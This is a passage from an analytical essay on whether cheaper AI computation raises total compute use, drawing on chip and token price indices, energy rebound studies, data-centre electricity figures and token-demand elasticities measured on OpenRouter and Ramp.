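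That figure describes companies that buy chips. Many AI developers rent them, and as rents rose during 2026, a renter could get fewer FLOP per dollar even while new chips offered buyers more. Rents are the better starting point for estimating what computation costs a user, and purchase prices for estimating how much capacity a given investment creates.

Two other trends give a rough estimate of the growth in FLOP per joule. Epoch AI found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power requirements doubled each year, which implies 25% more computation per unit of energy each year. OpenAI's disclosures allow a check. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that their computing power rose over the same period from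 the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.74 million. Computing power per gigawatt therefore grew about 1.8-fold in two years, or about a third a year.

The rounding in "0.2 gigawatts" alone means that annual gain could be anywhere from about 16% to 49%. The check is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI worked out the number of chips partly from the power figures.

Raw FLOP can also understate chips' improvement at inference, where a processor often waits for data from memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The difference comes from a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, accounts for memory and communication between chips. A chip that waits less performs more of the FLOP in its specification, so the FLOP performed for agents may have grown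 faster than the chips' theoretical capacity.

### What has happened to prices

Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens, and its developer launches a much better one at the same price. A few months earlier, a model of that higher quality cost $6, so the price of that quality has fallen by two-thirds. A matched-model index does not record this drop because it tracks each product's price separately, and neither model's price has changed.

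*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices, mostly from archived web pages, with a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores. A hedonic regression relates the logarithm of each model's price to its capability and the month, and the month effects show how prices have changed at constant quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the quality-adjusted index by 40% a year.

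The average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms. Models also became more capable over the same period, and at market prices for capability this improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Adjusted for capability, the price therefore fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, which means each year's price was 0.60 times the previous year's.

An earlier version of the paper gave 10% and 52%, and those figures may still circulate. They included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live pages instead of archived ones. The median price change was zero among models with prices in both July and August, so the index's sharp fall in August came from the change of source. The new version also withdraws a result about the price per completed task.

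The estimated 40% annual fall is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu also rebuilt the capability scale without six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, but the gaps between their scores changed, and the estimated annual fall shrank to between 29% and 32%, depending on the statistical method.

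Epoch AI finds much larger declines by measuring the price of reaching a fixed test score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4's performance on difficult science questions. By comparison, a 40% annual fall is about 1.7-fold.

One reason for the gap is that Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches the score, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale. This can explain only part of the gap, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability, the price still fell only 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data also start earlier and include scores that models had only just reached, where prices tend to fall fastest.

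Zhu's index also gives every model the same weight, regardless of how much it is used. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter, a related index fell 7-fold a year without weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted models by token usage. If that held across the market, the 40% figure would greatly understate how fast the price of a typical token fell, though the subset is small and covers only one year.

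The index did not fall between January and July 2026, while Kress told investors that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% between May and November. Both can be true because the periods barely overlap, and because the average price customers pay falls when they switch to cheaper models, even if list prices stay the same.

Many users care about the price of a finished task, which can fall even while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer, but the cost fell only about threefold. The price per token must therefore have almost tripled.

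The example works out to a fall of about fivefold a year, and the essay's general estimate is five- to tenfold. In September 2026, Epoch AI's David Roodman estimated the fall at 13-fold. Zhu could not test that figure because the study's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models used to calculate it and rely on token counts from a single summer.

An elasticity must pair the price of something with the quantity of that same thing. Token prices should be paired with the number of tokens, and the price of a task done to a fixed standard with the number of such tasks. Combining a 13-fold fall in the price of a task with growth in tokens does not give a valid elasticity.

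### Training runs, chips and their users

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used for training, so researchers estimate it. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the usual method, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, often about 30%. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so training a model on 100,000 of them for 100 days takes 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.6 million seconds, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest runs in its data, is about twice that.

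Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold). Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year over the same period, according to Epoch AI. These rates imply that developers got about 43% more FLOP per dollar each year, close to the 49% annual gain for chip purchases. The trend does not fit every year equally well, since GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

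Sales figures and company accounts provide firmer evidence about the stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Companies added 2.7 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. New capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock should also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

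The same method gives a rough total for the world's stock of AI chips, which was equivalent to 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 30% of full speed, that stock would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for nearly 400 training runs the size of Grok 4's. But nobody knows the average rate of use worldwide. At 10% the total would be 0.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 3.2 × 10²⁹. Estimates of growth are more reliable than estimates of the total, because a constant error in the assumed rate of use cancels out.

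OpenAI was probably the largest single user at the end of 2025, with computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), 17 times as much as two years earlier. Epoch AI's central estimates for the next four are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its own researchers, other products and cloud customers. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, about 30% of the world's stock.

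Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If the price of computation had fallen in line with chip prices, Anthropic's compute would have grown about sixfold a year. Rents have risen, so the true figure for 2026 is lower, perhaps much lower.

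The evidence is weakest on how compute is split between training and inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which had taken a larger share in 2024. If the final training run takes less than a quarter of research spending, as at the developers in Ostrovsky's chart, it is less than an eighth of OpenAI's computation. The fivefold growth in training runs, the figure most often quoted, would then describe only a small part of the total. OpenAI's split is also weak evidence about the seven-tenths of the world's chips that the five developers do not use.

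### Which inputs can carry a conclusion

The table collects the inputs, with changes per year unless it says otherwise.

| Input | Latest estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain in training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Algorithmic gain in inference | about 3× | unknown |
| FLOP per dollar, buying chips | 1.49× | near zero growth in some periods, a doubling in others |
| FLOP per joule | about 1.3× | 1.2× to 1.5× |
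| List price per token, constant quality | 40% fall | 10% to 59% fall |
| Price of reaching a fixed test score | 5- to 13-fold fall | up to a 900-fold fall |
| Compute of leading training runs | 5× | 4× to 6× |
| Installed chip capacity | about 3× in 2025 | 2.5× to 3.3× across recent measures |
| Inference share of OpenAI's compute, 2025 | about half | unknown for most other users |

The figures for training runs and chips are good enough to establish that total compute is growing severalfold a year. FLOP per dollar is also a usable measure over periods of several years.

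The algorithmic gain is too uncertain to determine how much efficiency changes total compute, and in some cases whether it raises or lowers it. If hardware improves 1.49-fold in a year and the algorithmic gain is between 2-fold and 50-fold, the formula in the previous section gives an elasticity between 0.63 and 0.91 at which total FLOP stays level. With an elasticity of 0.8, total FLOP would rise by 20% in a year if the algorithmic gain were 2-fold and fall by 37% if it were 50-fold. With an elasticity of 1.2, it would rise by 85% with a 2-fold gain and by 250% with a 50-fold gain.

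Claims based on the price of reaching a fixed test score have a similar problem, because the choice of score can change the answer a hundredfold. The FLOP-per-joule figure is good enough for a rough energy estimate but not for detecting a small change. Forecasts that depend on inference's share of worldwide computation are close to guesswork, because so little is known about how most chip users divide their computation between inference and other uses.

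## What measured rebound in energy and computing shows

The effect of efficiency on total compute also depends on how strongly use responds to price. Few people have measured that response for AI, but economists have spent decades measuring its equivalent for energy. Their estimates of rebound range from almost nothing to well over 100%, partly because they count different things.

Suppose a driver buys a car that burns less fuel per kilometre. If she drives further because each kilometre is cheaper, the extra fuel is direct rebound. If she spends the money she saves on a flight, the fuel for the flight is indirect rebound. If millions of people buy such cars, demand for fuel falls, fuel gets cheaper and other people burn more of it. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of these responses, plus any extra energy use from faster economic growth.

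### Direct rebound in driving and at home

Most estimates of direct rebound are based on price elasticities. The fuel cost of a kilometre halves whether fuel becomes half as expensive or cars become twice as efficient, so economists usually assume that drivers respond to both in the same way. Economists can then use changes in fuel prices, which are easy to observe, to predict the effect of better engines. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) reviews the more rigorous studies of driving and household electricity in rich countries. Elasticities were generally between 0.05 and 0.40, which implies a direct rebound of 5% to 40%, and most studies fell between 5% and 25%.

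Small and Van Dender (2006), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, used data on US states from 1966 to 2001. They jointly estimated three equations for how far adults drive, how many vehicles they own and how much fuel those vehicles burn per mile. This accounted for the possibility that people who expect to drive a lot may choose efficient cars. They found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run, after people had adjusted their habits and their cars.

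At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997–2001, the same model gave a rebound of only 2.2% in the short run and 10.7% in the long run. Small and Van Dender attribute the decline mainly to rising incomes. As people earn more, their time becomes more valuable, so fuel makes up a smaller share of the total cost of a trip, which includes the time spent driving. Even with fuel prices 58% higher, long-run rebound would have been 15.3%.

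*Rebound 2007*, Greene's study of national data for 1966–2007, found a similar decline but also cast doubt on using price elasticities to estimate the rebound. Petrol prices affected how far Americans drove, while fuel efficiency had no detectable direct effect. If that is right, price elasticities overstate the rebound. Other findings are mixed. Among the studies that Gillingham and colleagues cite, one found that drivers respond less to efficiency than to fuel prices, one found no difference and one found that they respond more. Drivers may respond more to fuel prices because they notice them more readily, or more to efficiency because they can count on it lasting for years.

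Household trials avoid this assumption because they change the equipment itself. Lucas Davis analysed a field trial in which households received efficient washing machines, and found that the elasticity of washing with respect to its cost was only 0.06. But the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, and households put more into each load. Davis and colleagues later studied a Mexican programme that subsidised the replacement of old appliances. Households used only 7% less electricity after replacing a refrigerator, and used more after replacing an air conditioner. The new appliances may well have been bigger or quieter, and the subsidy also left people with more money to spend.

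Gillingham and colleagues therefore distinguish a pure efficiency gain, which costs nothing and changes nothing else about the product, from a package of changes. A new AI model is usually a package, because it is better as well as cheaper to run.

In 2007, Sorrell published the main report of a UK Energy Research Centre project that had reviewed more than 500 studies and reports. He concluded that direct rebound for heating, cooling and driving in rich countries was probably below 30%, and that it would shrink as people came closer to having all the warmth and travel they wanted. There was much less evidence about businesses. In poorer countries, where many people want far more heating, cooling or transport than they can afford, direct rebound may sometimes exceed 100%.

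### From one product to a whole economy

Respending is the simplest of the wider effects to estimate. Researchers often use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how much energy goes into an average dollar of spending. Gillingham and colleagues report rebound estimates of roughly 5% to 15%. This method holds prices fixed, so it omits the effects of any price changes when demand for energy falls.

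If American cars burn less oil, the world price drops and other users buy more. With straight-line supply and demand, the share of the saving lost this way is d/(d + s), where d is the price elasticity of demand and s is the price elasticity of supply. The share is about 30% if d is 0.4 and s is 1.0, and 75% if d is 0.6 and s is 0.2. It cannot reach 100%, because the price stays down only if producers sell less oil than before.

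People who argue that efficiency causes backfire across an economy therefore usually appeal to growth. Cheaper energy services make some industries more productive, those industries expand, and their inventions may spread to others. Gillingham and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because energy mostly complements labour and machinery rather than replacing them. They doubt that total rebound usually exceeds 60%. That figure is their judgement, the sum of 30% for consumers' own responses, 25% for lower energy prices and 5% for growth.

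The Breakthrough Institute argues in *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* that the E2e scholars left out the most important mechanisms, namely producers' ability to substitute energy for other inputs and the accompanying gains in the productivity of labour and capital. It also accuses them of choosing studies selectively and ignoring several with much higher estimates of rebound.

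General equilibrium models do include producers. They are sets of equations for how an economy's industries, households and trading partners respond to prices. A researcher runs the model with and without an efficiency gain and compares energy use. The run without the gain supplies the counterfactual that history lacks, though its accuracy depends on the equations. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, collected 21 studies of this kind and 12 that used other methods.

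| Method | Studies | Average economy-wide rebound |
|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium models of regional, national or world economies | 21 | 58% |
| Other macroeconomic models | 4 | 62% |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% |

(Growth accounting divides economic growth into the parts due to labour, capital and technical progress, and then assigns some of the growth in energy use to technical progress.)

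The individual studies vary more than the averages suggest. When efficiency improves by 5% across all industries, the rebound in electricity use is 131% in a model of Scotland and 27% in a model of the United Kingdom. The difference is largely due to Scotland exporting a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain. In the UK model, rebound rises from 21% to 47% if the supply of labour can respond to higher wages. One of the statistical studies gives estimates for individual countries from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, a range that Brockway and colleagues call implausible.

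The 104% average also appears to rely, questionably, on one study's short-run estimate of 90%. The same study found a long-run rebound of −36%, meaning energy use fell by more than the expected saving. Using the long-run figure would lower the average to about 73%.

### Evidence from national time series

In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2019), Bruns, Moneta and Stern tried to estimate rebound with as few economic assumptions as possible. They predicted American energy use, energy prices and GDP, each from the past values of all three, then used a machine-learning technique to split the prediction errors into statistically independent shocks. They counted a fall in energy use as an efficiency gain if it did not come from a shock to prices or GDP. Four years after such a gain, energy use was back to roughly its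 old level, a rebound of about 100%.

A small model like this can easily leave out something important. In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?* (2021), Berner, Bruns and colleagues added information from 41 to 56 other economic series for each country and still found rebounds of 78% to 101% after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Neither study measures efficiency gains directly. If energy use dips temporarily for some other reason that the model doesn't account for, the dip will look like an efficiency gain followed by complete rebound. The method also misses efficiency gains that are part of a general improvement in productivity.

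The method used by Bruns and colleagues also misses rebound that happens immediately, as when a carmaker uses a better engine to build a heavier car. They calculate that if the true rebound is 50% but a quarter of the potential saving disappears immediately, the method would show only 33%.

These results are consistent with the low figures for driving. Studies of direct rebound mostly cover households that already own a car or an air conditioner, over a few years. The economy-wide studies also cover businesses, energy prices and growth. I think the evidence for a substantial economy-wide rebound, perhaps half of the expected saving, is fairly good. The evidence that it reaches 100% is much weaker, because it depends on a few statistical studies that infer efficiency gains indirectly.

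### Lighting and irrigation

Lighting has the longest record for a single service. Jeff Tsao and colleagues estimated in 2010 that people had spent a roughly constant share of GDP, about 0.7%, on light for three centuries, as candles gave way to gas and then electricity. If that share stays constant, doubling the efficiency of lamps leads people to buy twice as much light and use the same energy as before, which is a rebound of 100%. But incomes also grew enormously, and richer people buy more light at any price. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that such historical data can separate the effect of efficiency from that of income.

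Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson tried to separate them for Britain. They estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light rose to about 1.7 in the nineteenth century and fell sharply in the twentieth. If so, a more efficient lamp would have caused backfire in Victorian Britain, when most homes were dim, but would be much less likely to do so today.

Lisa Pfeiffer and Cynthia Lin found that Kansas farmers who switched to more efficient irrigation sprinklers, with state subsidies, pumped more groundwater, partly because they moved to crops that need more water. According to Epoch AI, greater efficiency has often raised total water consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs.

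Sorrell (2007) considers backfire most likely for general-purpose technologies, especially when producers adopt them early. His examples are steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth. Backfire is much less likely for home insulation, which saves energy without making new products or industries possible. AI looks more like the steam engine in this respect, but the resemblance is not enough to estimate an elasticity.

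### A trillionfold fall in the cost of computing

According to Epoch AI, the economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, an average of about 36% a year.

A rough calculation puts the elasticity close to 1. It uses Nordhaus's average rate of price decline and computers' share of GDP, which rose to about 1% in 2000 and later fell to 0.6%. It assumes that the share would have stayed constant if the price of computing had not changed, and that the price kept falling at Nordhaus's rate after 2000. The fall in the share over the next 25 years then implies an elasticity of about 0.95, or about 0.91 if the price fell only half as fast. The share was negligible in 1959, but even a hundredfold rise between then and 2000 implies an elasticity of only about 1.25.

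When prices fall this fast, an elasticity slightly above or below 1 is enough to make an industry's share of the economy grow or shrink. Similarly, a tenfold gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms would raise total FLOP by 78% if the elasticity were 1.25, but lower it by 11% if the elasticity were 0.95.

The calculation attributes the whole change in computing's share to price, which is certainly too simple. Still, an analyst in 1999 who extended the trend of the previous four decades would have been badly wrong.

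### Data-centre electricity

Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres used about 205 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. Over that period the number of computing jobs grew about 6.5-fold, so the energy per job fell by roughly 84%, or 20% a year.

Flat electricity use in this episode is compatible with almost any rebound, depending on how much the number of jobs would have grown without the efficiency gains, although people often cite the episode as evidence against the Jevons paradox. The table shows the rebound for four possibilities.

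| Growth in jobs without the efficiency gains, 2010–2018 | Rebound |
|---|---|
| 6.5-fold | 0% |
| 3-fold | 23% |
| 2-fold | 44% |
| None | 107% |

The gains backfired only if the number of jobs would have grown by less than 6% in eight years without them. That seems very unlikely, since video streaming and smartphones spread around the world in that period. It is less unlikely if we assume that server prices would not have fallen either, because efficient servers were usually also cheaper per job.

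The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by about 12% a year from 2017 and reached about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, as reported in *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026). At that growth rate, data centres would have used about 210 TWh in 2018, which is close to Masanet's figure.

Either demand growth sped up or efficiency gains slowed. From 2010 to 2018, the number of jobs grew by about 26% a year while energy per job fell by 20% a year. For electricity use to grow by 12% a year after that, the number of jobs must have grown by 40% a year if energy per job kept falling at the same rate. If jobs instead kept growing by 26% a year, energy per job must have fallen by only 11% a year. The totals alone cannot show which happened, and a "job" is a poor unit once some jobs are AI training runs.

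Some of the earlier savings cannot be repeated. Operators moved work from half-idle servers in small server rooms to busier ones in large data centres, and wasted less energy on cooling. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures for the data centres that trained four large language models, including GPT-3. Those sites used only 8% to 20% more energy than their computing equipment did, so eliminating cooling and all other overheads would have saved at most 17% of their energy.

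AI can't explain the whole increase either. Electricity use began to climb five years before ChatGPT's release, and Rottenberg and colleagues also attribute the growth to cloud computing, online media and social platforms. Estimates of AI's share vary widely, partly because operators find it increasingly hard to separate AI from their other work. The evidence for 2025 is clearer, since the IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half that year.

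*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* cites a projection that the world's data centres will use 945 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 15% a year from 2024. American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and could use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The width of that range is a reason to treat such projections with caution. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) recall that forecasters during the dot-com boom, who had poor data and underestimated efficiency gains, predicted a surge in computing's energy use that never came.

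Optimistic forecasts are no more reliable. David Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink. Luccioni and colleagues object that greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce total use. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions were 48% above their 2019 level, and a year later that they were 54% above it. But those totals cover far more than training, so they do not show whether the prediction was right.

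### Google's energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, 33 times less than a year earlier. Its data centres used about 31 TWh in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. Together these figures are not a good example of the Jevons paradox, because the first measures electricity per prompt for one product and the second measures the total used by Google's data centres.

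A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.3% of the electricity that Google's data centres used in 2024. Using all of that electricity would take about 350 billion prompts a day, more than 40 for every person on Earth. Most of it must therefore go to other uses, such as search, video, cloud customers, training and heavier AI tasks.

The median also barely reflects the few very long requests that can dominate the average. An analyst could not calculate a rebound for Gemini from a company-wide electricity total, because the calculation requires the assistant's own total energy use in both years and an estimate of how many prompts people would have sent if each prompt still used as much energy as before.

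### Energy use outside the data centre

AI can also change how much energy its users consume. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* estimates that full adoption in the United States would save 0.22 quads (one quad is about 293 TWh) in commercial buildings but add 1.25 in industry and 1.12 in freight transport. The net increase would be 2.16 quads, with a 90% range from 0.52 to 4.12, compared with the 0.6 quads that American data centres used in 2023.

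*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* derives these results from assumed responses, because nobody has yet measured the rebound from AI in these sectors. At the midpoints of its ranges, AI cuts the energy per unit of industrial output by about 17%, so output in the affected activities has to grow by 20% to cancel the saving. In the model, output grows by 58%, and industry uses 31% more energy. With the weaker demand response that the model assumes for commercial buildings, output would grow by only 14%, and industry would use about 5% less energy. Whether the model shows industry using more or less energy therefore depends on a demand assumption taken from studies of other technologies.

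### How far AI resembles these cases

Rebound in driving and heating is limited because people have only so much time to drive and want their homes only so warm. Similar limits apply to people who read a chatbot's answers, but much less to companies that run agents unattended. The history of lighting suggests that demand for a service can be elastic while most people have much less of it than they want, and become inelastic later. Demand for AI could follow the same course, but nobody knows how close it is to becoming inelastic.

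Computation's share of a user's costs varies by use, but electricity is almost always a small share of the cost of computation. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent chip. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the chip rents for $2 an hour, electricity is about 4% of the rent. An efficiency gain that reduced only the energy per FLOP would then lower prices very little. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the direct rebound would be about 7%, unless a shortage of power was limiting how many chips a site could run. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips as well as electricity, so they can cause a much larger rebound.

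New uses are the strongest reason to expect AI to differ from cars and home heating. More efficient engines mostly led people to take a few more trips, while cheaper steam power and computing led businesses to do things they had not done before. An elasticity measured among existing customers would have missed much of that growth in use. Cheaper AI could have a similar effect if it takes over work that people now do. In that case, studies of today's chatbot users would understate the eventual rebound.

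Rebound estimates also depend on how long people have to adjust. Small and Van Dender found that long-run rebound in driving is about five times as large as short-run rebound, and drivers had several decades of fairly stable technology in which to adjust. AI prices and models change within months. A company may need longer than that to redesign its work around a cheaper model, and by then another model may have replaced it. Studies of AI prices can therefore measure mainly the short-run response. Multiplying that response by five would not give a reliable long-run estimate, because AI's long-run response may be larger or smaller than that of drivers.

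## How demand for AI responds when tokens get cheaper

Tokens became much cheaper in 2026, and customers bought many more of them. Estimates of the price elasticity of this demand range from below 1 to nearly 7. A more efficient algorithm raises total compute if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, so the direction of the effect depends on which estimate is used. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they measure.

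### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from many companies through one account. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use there grew 44-fold while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token fell 83%. These figures exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models, reseller traffic and customers who use their own access keys.

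The simplest estimate of the elasticity is ln 44 ÷ ln 5.9, or about 2.1. It attributes all of the growth to the fall in price, although better models and new customers would have raised token use even at January's prices. Vercel, a cloud company that runs a similar service, reported that its customers paid almost 20% more per token in May 2026 than in April but used 20% more tokens. For that month, the same formula gives an elasticity with the wrong sign, implying that higher prices increase token use.

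The table shows how OpenRouter's elasticity changes with the growth that would have happened anyway.

| Growth in tokens at constant prices, January–November 2026 | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 7-fold | 1.0 |
| 15-fold | 0.6 |

An earlier period on the same platform gives a rough estimate of how much use would have grown without the price drop. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, counted 3.23 trillion tokens a week in late August 2025 and 9.89 trillion 26 weeks later, while the list prices of individual models barely changed. At that pace, use would grow about sevenfold in the 45 weeks from January to November, and removing that growth leaves an elasticity of about 1.0. The comparison is far from exact, because cheaper new models kept arriving during Lisk's period and growth might have slowed in 2026 if prices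 had not changed.

OpenRouter also publishes its own elasticity measure, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (up to 16 November). Growth from other causes could produce most of this decline by itself, even if customers stayed just as responsive to price. Suppose the true elasticity is always 1 and use would grow 75% a quarter at constant prices, which is Lisk's pace. If the price falls by only 12% in a quarter, the simple formula gives 5.4, because it divides a lot of unrelated growth by a small price change. If the price falls by 60%, the formula gives 1.6. EconoTimes notes that use and spending moved more closely together earlier in the year, so the price probably fell much faster later.

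The average price of tokens falls when companies cut their list prices, but also when customers switch to cheaper models. Open models account for 19% of businesses' token use but only 4% of their spending, according to figures cited in *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026). Their tokens therefore cost about 82% less on average than other models' tokens, so any shift towards them lowers the average price even if list prices stay the same.

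### What companies pay

A second large dataset comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' purchases. Its index covers subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens bought directly (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reports that token use in Ramp's data grew 11.1-fold while spending grew 4.7-fold, and puts the elasticity at 4.3.

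That elasticity of 4.3 was calculated from a price fall of 43%. If spending grew 4.7-fold and tokens 11.1-fold, the average price must have fallen by 58%, and the same formula gives 2.8. Tunguz's elasticity of 6.8 for OpenRouter has the same problem, because a 50-fold rise in tokens and a 21-fold rise in spending imply 4.5. Even the corrected figures treat all growth in token use as a response to price.

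Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* that analysts at the consultancy Bain found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. That works out to an elasticity of about 2.5. But Bain attributes the growth to companies feeling compelled to upgrade to newer models and to agents using more tokens per query as they became capable of harder tasks, both of which could have happened without a price cut.

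Rogelberg also reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the combination of cheaper tokens and higher spending "Jevons paradox in action". However, Salas writes in *LLM Token Expenditure Index* that the index tracks the average price per million tokens, weighted by expenditure. It therefore does not measure total spending.

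The weighting greatly affects the measured price. Suppose customers spend $90 each on two models, one costing $0.10 per million tokens and the other $10. They get 909 million tokens for $180, an average of about $0.20 per million. The expenditure-weighted price is $5.05, because each model receives half the money. If customers move money from the cheap model to the expensive one, the index rises even though total spending stays at $180. A doubling of the index therefore suggests that buyers moved towards more expensive models, but it doesn't show how much they spent in total.

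Google also publishes token counts, which rose about 330-fold, from 9.7 trillion a month in May 2024 to 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026. Use of its models by outside developers grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Dubach compares this growth with the five- to thirteenfold annual fall in the price of a fixed level of performance and finds the two roughly equal, which would mean an elasticity near 1. Dubach acknowledges that the comparison proves nothing by itself, since Google does not sell its tokens at fixed-performance prices.

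### A summer discount on two models

A sudden price cut on some models but not others gives better evidence of how demand responds to price than a year of growth does. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (low-cost). OpenRouter offered Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which brought the combined discounts to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra.

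OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the list-price cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese models had put OpenAI under pressure to justify its prices, so competition may have determined how much of the savings customers received.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold during the discount, compared with the weeks before, and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which stayed at list price, rose only 1.1-fold. All three models were new, so Sol's growth gives some idea of how much the others would have grown without a discount. Adjusting for this growth gives an elasticity of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Both would be slightly higher if the calculation accounted for the first three days, when the discount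 was only 50%. Use of Sol also jumped when it was offered at half price on 17 August.

These elasticities measure demand for two models, not for AI as a whole. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Rival companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three-quarters of the gain came from rivals. A customer who switches a job to another company's model adds to that company's sales but may add nothing to total demand.

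Changes in share can also overstate switching. If Terra and Luna had taken no tokens from any other model, their growth would have increased OpenRouter's total by about 8%, and other models' combined share would still have fallen by 7 points. Use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discount. How many tokens those models lost depends on how fast they would have grown without the discount, which nobody knows. Either way, the episode cannot show what would happen if all models became cheaper at once.

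Use can grow for reasons other than price, which makes the effect of a price change easy to misjudge. When OpenRouter's half-price offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, because only OpenAI's own cuts remained. Yet daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than the discount-period average. Only 32% of the customers who had tried the two models kept using them, so those who stayed must have been unusually heavy users. The higher price is very unlikely to have attracted them. Adoption was probably still growing, and some companies may have tested the models during the discount before moving larger jobs to them.

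### Estimates from demand models

Economists have tried to remove such influences statistically. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that several companies often host the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices. Because the model is identical, differences in model quality cannot explain why customers prefer one host over another.

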